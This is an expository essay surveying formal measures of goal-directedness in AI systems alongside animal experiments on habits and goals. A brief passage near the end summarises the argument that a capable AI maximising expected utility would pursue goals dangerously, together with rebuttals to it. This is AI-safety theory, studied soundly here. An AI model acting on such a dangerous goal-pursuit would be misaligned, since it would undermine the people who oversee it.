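A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 per trial, so it takes about 36 trials on average to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the goal-directed policy.

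Doubling every utility leaves this score unchanged, and a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as far from chance. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can instead give a negative score to systems that do worse than random.

But the score does not penalise behaviour that a simple reaction can explain. The perfect mouse follows a stimulus-response rule with two entries: if the cheese is on the left, go left; if it is on the right, go right. This rule predicts everything the mouse does, yet the mouse still gets the highest possible score for wanting cheese.

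Suppose the same mouse finds the cheese 20 times out of 20, ten times on each side. By Orseau and colleagues' formulas, a mouse that reliably wants cheese is then about a million times more probable than one that chooses at random. But an agent with the single goal of getting cheese is only about 6 times more probable than devices that react to the side the cheese is on. This small lead arises because the agents have one unknown error rate, while the devices have to learn the response to each side separately. A high score for goal-directedness rules out chance, but it leaves open whether the goal is a better description than the rule.

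MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a windy grid where a system has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they extended the goal from one square to four, the score of the best policy for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. Many policies achieve an easy goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead used a neural network to search for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The system was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal covering only those squares described it better than the goal the experimenters had set.

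The search for a best-fitting goal has to exclude some goals in advance, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over chosen variables, such as the mouse's position or whether it gets the cheese, and leaving out the actions themselves. They accept that the result depends on which variables are chosen. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

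### Later measures and a sceptical reply

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and look for a measure that is easier to compute. They generate one set of policies by choosing rewards at random and solving for the best behaviour, and another by choosing actions at random. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probability under the first procedure to its probability under the second. In practice, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

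In small artificial environments, the most informative clue to goal-directedness was whether a policy took actions that left it in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed did this less often and kept more states within reach. Here too, the contrast is between goal-directed and random policies, so the classifier could rate a well-chosen reactive rule as goal-directed.

Other researchers have tried to separate what a system aims at from what it is able to do. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, first measures a system's influence over an outcome as the difference between the outcome's probability when the system does its best to achieve it and when it does its best to avoid it. A separate "intention quotient" then scores how strongly the system's behaviour suggests that it is aiming at the outcome. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*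 (2025) scores performance from 0 for random choice to 1 for full use of the system's capabilities, so a clumsy system can still score highly if it does its best.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such number can be an objective measure. They object that the same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad goals. A mouse that runs down a corridor to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its run fits all three. They also object that the single-agent models behind these measures leave out how agents reason about each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the other is reasoning about it in turn. Models that include this reasoning quickly become too large to solve. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures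 only how well a formal model fits the system.

This conclusion is right, but less damaging than their title suggests. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative and present the result as a subjective probability. Once someone has fixed the goals, the devices and the priors, the question of which description predicted better has a definite answer. The objection about fine detail does limit what we can learn from a score. If two goals call for the same actions in every situation observed, a calculation based on those actions can separate them only through the priors.

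### Reading an automaton's states as beliefs

All these measures work from the outside. If we know the mechanism, we can instead ask whether its internal states make sense as beliefs. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from an automaton whose output depends only on its current state. They assign to each state a belief, in the form of probabilities for the hidden condition of some imagined world. The assignment has to pass two tests:

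- When an input arrives, the belief assigned to the next state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and the new input.
- The output in each state must be the best action for someone with that belief and the assumed goal.

If the automaton passes both, Biehl and Virgo propose to call the automaton together with this interpretation an agent.

The thermostat with the two-degree band can pass if we assume that the house is always in one of two conditions, "needs heat" or "does not need heat". A reading below 19 appears only when the house needs heat, and a reading above 21 only when it does not. Readings in between appear equally often in both conditions, and only while the condition stays the same. We then interpret the state "on" as the certain belief that the house needs heat, and "off" as the certain belief that it does not. A reading of 20 gives no reason to change the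 belief, and the thermostat's state does not change either. If the goal is to heat the house exactly when it needs heat, every output is the best one.

The belief can also be uncertain. Biehl and Virgo build an automaton from a standard decision problem by Edward Sondik, in which the internal state is a number m from 0 to 1. They interpret m as the probability that the first of two possible hidden conditions holds. The automaton takes one action if m is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. Starting from m = 0.5, an input of "1" moves m to 0.648 and an input of "2" moves it to 0.12, as Bayes' rule requires. A second "2" moves it to 0.105, which is below the threshold, so the action changes.

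Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so the thermostat's "needs heat" does not have to match anything in the house. Their tests also require exact use of Bayes' rule, which excludes any system that reasons only approximately. The tests are pass-or-fail, so a system could follow its supposed beliefs almost perfectly and still fail.

McGregor and colleagues ask a similar question about outward behaviour alone. They add a success signal, which the system cannot see, to an imagined environment and suppose that the system tries to make success happen at least once. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every deterministic policy is the only best policy for some environment and goal of this kind. They do this by imagining a world in which the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. For example,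 the wall-following triangle is an ideally rational agent in a world where failing to turn at a wall makes success impossible.

McGregor and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on whether anyone can distinguish agents from other systems as Orseau and colleagues propose. Being optimal for some goal indeed doesn't show that a system is an agent, but it is less clear that the theorem rules out telling agents apart by comparing probabilities. The goal tailored to the wall-follower takes about as much space to specify as the wall-follower itself, so a prior that favours short goals would give that goal little weight. The theorem does establish that the distinction depends entirely on the choice of prior. McGregor and colleagues have not yet found a way to say which interpretations are better than others, and they suspect that the answer lies in the limits on a system's memory and computing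 power.

Their framework also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose a system's first action has a 90% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, the system moves to room X, and if it fails, to room Y, but the system cannot tell the rooms apart. Its next action will succeed if it chooses A in X or B in Y. Only the first success counts, so its next action matters only if it is in Y, and it should choose B. An observer who infers its beliefs from this choice might conclude that it is sure it is in Y, although the probability of that is only 10%.

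For a system with no memory, the best policy is sometimes to choose at random, and McGregor and colleagues give a case in which no set of beliefs that updates in the way they require fits such a policy. According to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), mathematicians could still help to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them in a real system.

### Changing what an action does

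Past behaviour may fit a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. No other rock could stop the water better, but this one would not grow if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it 70% of the time and going left 30%. The experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, which makes going left the better choice, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse switches to going left, that is evidence that it chose its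 direction because of the consequences.

Further changes can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter delivers the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice.

The thermostat fails this test, since it switches at the same temperatures even when it controls a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy is usually fixed. In such cases the goal explains why the system has its particular rules, which can then be used to predict what it will do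 next.

Kenton and colleagues make two objections to Orseau and colleagues' approach. The first is that a policy for a single yes-or-no choice is already so short that describing it by a goal can hardly make it shorter, which fits the odds of only 6 to 1 for the perfect mouse. The second is that a method based only on a system's actual behaviour may classify the rock as an agent. This seems less serious, because "stays where it is" describes a very simple device, which would be a strong alternative to any goal we gave the rock. But the objection holds in general, because two robots on an open grid, one with a table of 9,900 entries and one with a planner, may make identical moves for years, and we cannot tell them apart by any calculation from those moves.

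Swapping the robots' controls, so that "left" moves them right, could distinguish the robot that plans from the one that uses a table, but only if the planner finds out about the swap. A planner with an outdated world model makes the same mistakes as a table, so Kenton and colleagues require that the system can learn of the change. Unlike the table, the planner has a world model in which correcting one clause is enough to correct all its moves.

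The test is difficult to apply because the experimenter must be able to alter each link between action and outcome, and must decide beforehand which parts of the situation count as alterable rules. MacDermott and colleagues object that this decision is arbitrary. They describe the same mouse with and without variables for the rules, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the description that includes them. The proof that the procedure works also assumes that agents always choose optimally. The procedure can also merge two agents. When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, for example, it assigns all their decisions to one agent.

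MacDermott and colleagues nevertheless accept that their score applies only to the conditions under which it was measured, and suggest that combining it with such changes might separate true goals from accidental ones. An experimenter can try this without a complete causal model. Psychologists who study animals often leave the action's effect alone and change how much the animal values the outcome, for example by making a food unpleasant and then watching whether the animal still works for it.

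## Animal experiments that separate fixed reactions, habits and goals

As long as a rat gets its usual food in the usual way, a list of its reactions and a description of its goal predict the same behaviour. To find out which description is better, an experimenter has to change something that only one of them includes. Psychologists have blocked the usual route to the food, changed the link between pressing a lever and getting food, or made the food unpleasant, and then watched what the animal did before it had much chance to learn anything new.

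Drummond and Niv (2024) compare what two early theories predict for a rat that presses a lever for food. According to Edward Tolman, the rat has learned that pressing leads to food, so it should press less if it stops wanting the food or if pressing stops producing it. Edward Thorndike thought that the food only strengthens a connection between the situation and the response. The connection contains nothing about the food, so neither change should affect the rat's pressing until new experience weakens the connection. Psychologists call this second kind of response a habit. A stimulus triggers it, and it persists when the animal no longer wants the outcome.

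### The goose and the wasp

Some behaviour looks purposeful although the animal never had to learn it. When an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, the goose looks at the egg, rises, places the underside of its beak on top of it and pulls it back, swinging its neck from side to side. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described this behaviour in 1938, and the University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition* calls it a classic fixed action pattern. A particular stimulus releases the pattern, which then runs to completion. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose goes on drawing its beak towards the nest with nothing under it. An observer who assumed that the goose's goal was to recover the egg would have expected it to stop or to look for the egg.

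The rule "if an egg is outside the nest, roll it in" covers this case only if the whole movement counts as one response. A moment-by-moment description must include some internal state, because a goose that sees no egg makes the movement only if it has already begun to roll one.

The goose's continued movement after the egg is removed is also weaker evidence against a goal than it seems. Mindreadings' *Fixed Action Pattern* simulates the goose as a control system, which, like a thermostat, acts to keep something it senses near a target. The simulated goose also keeps moving when the thing it controls suddenly disappears. Taking the egg away removes the feedback that a goal-directed goose would need to correct itself. A better test would leave the object in view and make the usual procedure fail.

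The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported a test of this sort in 1879. A female digger wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and pulls the cricket in. Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside. She brought it back to the entrance and went in alone again, and she did the same all forty times he moved it. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, retold the story in a 1963 book about the brain. Dennett used it repeatedly over thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", after the wasp's genus *Sphex*, for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

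Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that observers had recorded much more variation than the popular version includes.

| Observer | Wasps | Response when the prey was moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times |
| Fabre, second colony | The same species | Pulled the prey straight in, many of them after two or three repeats |
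| George and Elizabeth Peckham | One American *Sphex* | Pulled it straight in after about four repeats on two days and seven on another |
| Gerard Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats |
| Walter Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Jane Brockmann | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, and 10 pulled the prey in sooner |

Of Brockmann's other nine wasps, five gave up searching for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons. Wooldridge probably took the story from *The Science of Life*, a 1931 book that describes Fabre's wasp and then the Peckhams' opposite result in the same paragraph, but he left out the Peckhams' result. Fabre regarded the wasps that saw through the trick as a minority, which suited his belief that God had created each species with fixed instincts.

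Describing even the wasp that repeated her visit forty times requires an automaton rather than a stimulus-response rule. When the cricket is at the entrance, she goes inside if she has just brought it there, and pulls it in if she has just come out. As with Suppes's rat, her last act is the internal state. Whenever the cricket is moved, she fetches it and returns to the first state, so a two-state table predicts an endless loop.

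The wasps that escaped from the loop must have had either a longer memory, which recorded that the trick kept happening, or some element of chance in their behaviour. If every wasp had a 4% chance of escaping at each repeat, about 12 out of 22 would still be repeating the visit after 15 trials, which matches Brockmann's figures for the wasps that either finished or escaped. But the Peckhams' wasp escaped within eight trials on three separate days, which a wasp with a 4% chance at each repeat would do only about one time in fifty. Either it was keeping some record of the trick, or some wasps escape more readily than others.

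Other behaviour requires much more memory. Baerends found that an *Ammophila* wasp tends several nests over a number of days, and begins some visits by inspecting the nest without bringing a caterpillar. He changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests and showed that how many she brings later that day, or even the next day, depends on what she found during the inspection.

Repeating the visit may also be more sensible than the story suggests. Teschner noted that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow so that they can grab the prey head first. Brockmann thought the repetition helped prevent prey from getting stuck, which easily happens if wasps pull it in backwards. If the world model includes these facts, the goal of getting the cricket safely underground also predicts some repetition. The same goal fits the behaviour of a wasp that Teschner watched on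 a steep slope, where her caterpillar kept sliding away. After six failures she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned round. Both this observation and the report of the wasp that went back forty times are single anecdotes.

### Tolman's mazes

Tolman used rats in mazes to test whether explaining what animals have learned requires goals, a question the goose and wasp examples leave open. In a 1930 experiment summarised in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, he and C. H. Honzik compared three groups. The first found food at the end of the maze from the first day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. The second never found food and kept making many wrong turns. The third found food only from day 11 onwards, and on day 12 its wrong turns fell sharply.

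If food strengthens connections between places and turns, the third group should have improved from day 11 at about the same pace as the first group did from day 1. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the layout while they wandered, but had no reason to use this knowledge until food appeared. In the terms used for the robot on the grid, they acquired a world model before they had a goal.

Stimulus-response theorists could reply using the work of Clark Hull, who in *Principles of Behavior* had urged psychologists to think of an animal as a "self-maintaining robot", to avoid crediting it with human thoughts. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, his approach aimed to calculate the probability of each response from variables such as habit strength, drive and incentive. The theorists could then say that the third group had already formed the right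 connections by day 11, and that the food only gave the rats an incentive to act on them. But for Hull, a connection grows stronger when the response reduces a drive such as hunger. For ten days the third group's turns had led to no food, so some other reward, perhaps release from the maze, would have to have strengthened the connections.

In another of Tolman's experiments, rats first learned an indirect path to food that lay ahead of them and to the right. Tolman and his colleagues then blocked this path and offered an array of new ones. As Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains, rats that had only learned which responses led to food should have taken path 9 or 10, which were most like the old path. Rats with some kind of map should have taken a path like number 6, which pointed towards the food, and the rats did favour that path.

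*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews experiments in which Tolman's group directly compared learning to go to a place with learning to make a particular turn. Rats ran in a maze shaped like a plus sign, starting from the north arm on some runs and from the south arm on others. In one task, the food was always in the same place, so the rats had to turn left from one start and right from the other. In the other task, the food was moved so that the same turn always led to it. The rats learned to go to a fixed place much faster than they learned to make a fixed turn.

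Hugh Blodgett and McCutchan got the opposite result with a different design. They always started their rats from the same arm and left the food in the same place, so the rats could reach it either by heading for that place or by repeating the same turn. The only landmark in the plain surroundings was a reflective disc ten inches across. When the experimenters moved the disc to the other side of the room, rats that steered by it should have gone to the opposite arm, but most made their usual turn.

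Goodman points out that a rat following the disc may be using a simple rule, "run towards the disc", instead of a map. Later experimenters therefore surrounded the maze with several landmarks and tested the rat by starting it from the opposite arm. A rat that has learned a place must now make the opposite turn to reach the food.

Laboratories kept getting mixed results through the 1940s and 1950s, until the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that a rat in a maze "will use all relevant cues" and is by nature neither a place learner nor a response learner. Rats tend to go to the place where the food was when there are many landmarks, and to repeat the turn they learned when there are few or when they are under stress. Most rats also go to the place after limited training and repeat the turn after extensive training, although rats swimming in water mazes do not always follow this order.

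Tolman had allowed for this in 1948, when he suggested that too many repetitions of one path, or too few landmarks, leave an animal with a narrow "strip-map" that it cannot use to find shortcuts. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading the 1948 article as Tolman's break with behaviourism badly distorts it.

A rat that heads for the same corner of the room from any starting point has learned more than a turn, but it may go there even when it no longer wants the food there. To test this, an experimenter has to change the value of the food.

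### Making the food unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether they pressed or not. In one experiment the rats received the two foods on separate days, and in another the foods alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then made half the rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, which gave them an aversion to it. The control group acquired an aversion to the other food instead. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food.

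In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. The control rats had also pressed the lever, eaten both foods and been ill, so general sickness or a loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson also tested the rats afterwards to check that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The test must be run without food. If pressing delivered the spoiled food, each delivery would punish the rat for pressing and weaken even a simple connection between lever and pressing, so both theories would predict less pressing. Without food, spoiling the food can reduce pressing only if the rat combines two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. Rats also press less when food stops coming, whatever they have learned, but this affects both groups, so the relevant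 measure is the difference between them.

Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, published in 2026, mice pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. Each mouse took two tests, one after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had been earning and one after the same access to a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other one. They had drunk about the same amount before each test, so a fuller stomach does not explain the difference.

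The goal alone does not predict these results, because the animal also has to know that the food has lost its value. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes rats that learned to press for pellets while hungry and took the unrewarded test when they were less hungry. Their pressing did not detectably fall unless they had previously eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. An observer who assumed that the rats already knew the pellets were worth less to them in that state would have predicted less pressing, and might have mistaken the continued pressing for a habit.

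Adams (1982) reported that, after extended training, rats went on pressing the lever even though they had acquired an aversion to the food. Their beliefs seemed not to affect their pressing. A rule that connected the lever with pressing now predicted their behaviour correctly, whereas the goal that had predicted it earlier in training gave the wrong prediction. Other experiments have found the same effect, but extended training does not always produce a habit. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*.

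### Stored values and searching ahead

To explain both results, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that the brain has two ways of working out how good an action is, and relies on whichever is likely to be more accurate at the time.

Their simplest example is a rat that has to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray. A *model-based* controller stores what each action leads to. Pressing leads to food in the tray, and entering the tray leads to eating. If eating is worth 1, the controller searches forward through these steps and gives pressing a value of 1 as well. Once the food becomes worthless, the value of eating drops to 0, and so does the value of pressing the next time the controller calculates it, even if the rat has not pressed the lever in the meantime.

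A *model-free* controller stores only a number for each action in each situation:

| Situation | Press lever | Enter tray |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| Food in the tray | 0 | 1 |

None of these numbers encodes which food the rat expects, or that it expects food at all. If the pellets make the rat ill in its home cage, the number for pressing stays at 1 until the rat presses again and finds out what happens. This kind of controller works like a stimulus-response rule. Daw and colleagues identify it with habit, and the model-based controller with goal-directed action.

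The model-free controller is also slow to learn, because it estimates the value of an action partly from its stored value for the next one. In a simple version, the controller moves each stored value halfway towards the reward it has just received plus the stored value of the next action. If both values start at 0, they change as follows:

| Rewarded trials | Value of pressing | Value of entering the tray |
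|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

After the first pellet, the controller still gives no value to pressing the lever, because entering the tray had no value when the rat pressed. A model-based controller can learn from the same trial that pressing leads to food, and can value both actions at once.

Daw and colleagues therefore expect the model-based controller to be more accurate early in training. But searching ahead takes time and memory, and it introduces errors that they assume build up with each step. Stored values need no search and may become more reliable after enough experience. The same trade-off appeared with the triangle that always took one route across the grid, where a table eventually did better than the goal.

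The account also explains when habits should not form. If a rat can press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, its experience is divided among more situations. Daw and colleagues assume that the rat expects the task to change and so gives old experience less weight. The stored values then never become reliable enough to control its behaviour. Entering the tray is only one step from the food, so searching ahead should stay accurate for that action even after the rat has begun to press the lever out of habit.

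These predictions fit the experiments that Daw and colleagues summarise, including some in which experimenters damaged parts of rats' brains:

| Training and brain | Lever-pressing after the food loses its value | Better description |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate training | Falls | Goal |
| Extensive training, one action and one food | Persists | Rule |
| Extensive training, two actions and two foods | Falls | Goal |
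| Extensive training, damage to dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum | Falls | Goal |
| Moderate training, damage to the prelimbic cortex | Persists | Rule |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for two separate controllers. Rats with damage to one brain area behave as though they only plan, while rats with damage to another behave as though they only have habits. Both groups can still do the task, so a test without devaluation would show little difference between them.

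The evidence on *when* each controller should take over is weaker. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the general pattern of existing results, not exact response rates, and they concede that the evidence about the tray is less persuasive. Their account also depends heavily on the assumption that each step of search adds error. That seems reasonable for a long sequence of actions, but a rat at a lever has to look only two steps ahead, and it is not obvious why this would be hard enough to make a stored value preferable.

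### Looking for habits in people

If repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits in rats, it should do the same in people. Until 2018, only one published experiment had shown this in people, reported by Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues in 2009. Its 31 participants practised pressing keys for snacks for either one day or three. Just after eating their fill of a snack, those who had practised for three days kept pressing for it more than those who had practised for one.

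de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits by overtraining, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid mild electric shocks. A white square on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which they could prevent by pressing the left pedal, and a square on the right warned of a shock to the right wrist. A square in the centre meant that they were safe. One group had two practice trials with each square and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that it could no longer give them a shock.

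Someone with a habit should keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist. More practice did not make the students more likely to do this. It also had no such effect in a second version with loud noises instead of shocks, in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

These failures do not show that people have no habits. In the shock experiment, the longer training was only 99 trials in a single session, and the final test had three trials with each square. The experimenters also told the students exactly what had changed, which is impossible with rats and probably made it easy to act on the goal. But de Wit and colleagues had at least 24 people in each group, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of the one Tricomi reported. A large effect of training should have shown up in at least one of the five experiments.

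Others have changed the link between action and outcome. In 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reported three experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely. After three days of training, the experimenters changed the rule so that pressing made the reward less likely. The overtrained participants cut back their pressing as much as people with less training.

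People who keep responding for an outcome they have been told to avoid may not be acting out of habit. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test that had seemed to reveal habits, and found that participants' knowledge of the outcomes could have guided their choices. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that the experimenter's attempt to devalue an outcome may not fully work. People who still want the outcome will then keep working for it, and their behaviour will look like a habit even though their goal predicts it. Adams and Dickinson had guarded against a version of this problem by checking how strong their rats' aversions were.

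Some recent experiments look for habits in how long people take to respond, rather than in which response they make. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, published in January 2026, participants had to replace a practised response with a different one under time pressure. More training made the switch slower. This suggests that the old response still interferes after people have adopted a new goal, though slowing a response is a weaker effect than determining which one people make. Time pressure does not settle the matter either, since *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared devaluation with a test in which people have to make new responses to familiar stimuli, and the two tests gave different results.

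For a rat with one lever, the better description can change during training even though the rat's daily behaviour looks the same. If the pellets make the rat ill early in training, the goal is the better predictor, and the rat should press less. After long training, the lever should trigger pressing anyway, but the goal may still better predict whether the rat then visits the food tray. In people, the number of repetitions has so far been a poor guide to when a goal stops predicting behaviour.

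## Why a goal that fits past behaviour can predict wrongly

A rat trained to press a lever for food may keep pressing after it no longer wants the food. An observer who inferred from the training that the rat's goal was to get food it wanted would wrongly predict that it would stop. Psychologists cannot read the rule the rat follows, so they have to work out from its behaviour why the prediction failed. With an invented machine whose program we know, we can see exactly where the rule produces different behaviour from what we would expect given the goal.

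### A robot that shoots at blue

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round and measures the colours in the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the part of the scene that looks blue, and moves on. That is its whole program. Anyone who watched it for a day would probably say it wanted to get rid of blue objects, and would predict most of its shots correctly.

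Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. Later he fits its camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that blue things look yellow and yellow things look blue.

| Situation | Prediction from "it wants less blue in the world" | Prediction from the program |
|---|---|---|
| A blue object is in view | Fires at it | Fires at it |
| The projector casts the hologram | Destroys the projector | Fires at the hologram on every visit |
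| Someone approaches with the lens | Stops them | Ignores them, unless they are wearing blue |
| The lens is on | Removes it, or fires at what looks yellow | Fires at what looks blue, which is really yellow |

The program is right every time. Adding a module with human intelligence that understood projectors would make no difference, because the program would not use the module's knowledge.

The predictions made from the goal hold only if the robot understands projectors and lenses, so one could keep the goal and explain the failed predictions by the robot's false beliefs. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai imagines a robot that does plan, but whose world model is a flat grid of coloured cells in which shooting a blue cell always changes its colour. This robot behaves just like Alexander's. To predict its behaviour from its goal, an observer has to know that its world model is this crude and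 never improves, which can't be learned from watching it in ordinary rooms.

One could also patch the goal to something like "minimise whatever your current visual system represents as blue, except holograms". Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. Each exception fixes a prediction that has already failed but doesn't help predict the next surprise. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

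The goal may instead belong to whoever built the robot. Suppose the US Department of Homeland Security designed it to fight terrorists who wore blue uniforms and had no holograms or lenses. That goal explains why the program looks for blue. It also predicts that the department will rewrite the program if the terrorists change to green uniforms. Until then the robot will keep shooting at blue, just as a thermostat wired to a cooler keeps switching at the old temperatures.

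### What the robot controls

Richard Kennaway, drawing on control theory, replied that the robot does have a goal, though a modest one. He described it as a control system like a thermostat. It controls the number of blue objects, its target is zero, and firing the laser brings the number closer to that target. This works only where lasers destroy blue objects. The robot cannot eliminate a blue object that no laser can damage, just as a thermostat cannot hold its set temperature against a strong enough heater, but Kennaway did not think this showed that the robot had no goal. In his view, any wish for it to be the best possible destroyer of blue objects would belong to its designers.

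Kennaway's description is useful for predicting results. We can use it to predict that if somebody brings ten blue chairs into the room, there will soon be none. To predict this from the program, we would also have to know what lasers do to chairs. But he seems to have picked the wrong quantity, because with the lens on, the robot destroys yellow chairs and leaves blue ones alone. In both cases it reduces the amount of blue in the camera image.

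A goal stated in terms of the image correctly predicts the effect of the lens. It also explains why the hologram defeats the robot, since firing at the hologram does not change the image. But it wrongly predicts that the robot will adopt new means, such as covering its camera to keep the image free of blue for ever. We can predict the result from the goal while the robot's one method works, but we need to know the program to predict what the robot will do when that method fails.

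### A utility function for any behaviour

If we may revise the goal after every surprise, we can always find one that fits. Write π(h) for the action a system takes after history h, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, defines the utility of an action a as

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

For any system, we can define a utility function that gives 1 for the action the system actually takes at each step and less for any other action. The system then gets the most it can at every step, so every system maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches.

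The proof needs a small change for systems that can stop early. A machine that switches itself off at its third step gets a total utility of 3, but it could get more by departing from that behaviour once and staying on. Setting the utility to zero for ever after the first departure removes this advantage. McGregor and colleagues, whose proof does the same, suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour in this way will rarely, if ever, be fruitful.

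Saying that a system has a goal therefore excludes no behaviour unless we restrict what counts as a goal. Shah was answering an argument about advanced AI that rests on "coherence arguments", which are meant to show that anyone who does not maximise expected utility is sure to lose out in some situation. For example, suppose someone will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. They end up with the apple they started with and three pence less. The argument was that a very capable AI would avoid such losses, so it would maximise expected utility and hence pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah objected to the last step because a utility function over whole histories can place a high value on making these circular trades, so maximising such a function does not make a system goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

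*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts also resists his conclusion. Restricting the utility function does restore some content. If utility may depend only on the fruit and money people end up with, and more money is better, then going round the circle is a mistake.

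Another reply is that Shah's utility function U is useless because writing it down requires a copy of the policy π, which makes U as long as π. If we write π as the open-grid robot's table, that copy takes 19,800 bits, whereas an observer who already has the planner can name the target in seven bits. U also predicts nothing new, since an observer who has seen the robot in half of its situations can fill in only half of U. This suggests we should accept a goal only if it makes the description shorter.

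### Planners and rewards that fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether preferring short descriptions would identify the sensible goal. They assume that the observer knows a person's entire policy and looks for a reward function and a planner that together produce it. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. Without further assumptions, the reward could be anything, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same policy.

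One might expect simplicity to exclude such contrived pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd ones that are all close to the shortest possible:

| Planner | Reward | Why the pair produces the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the policy's action, 0 for any other | The policy's action always scores highest |
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The reward has no effect |
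| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the policy's action, 0 for any other | The policy's action always scores lowest |

The greedy pair is the same as Shah's construction. To see why these pairs are so short, let L be the length of the shortest pair that produces the policy.

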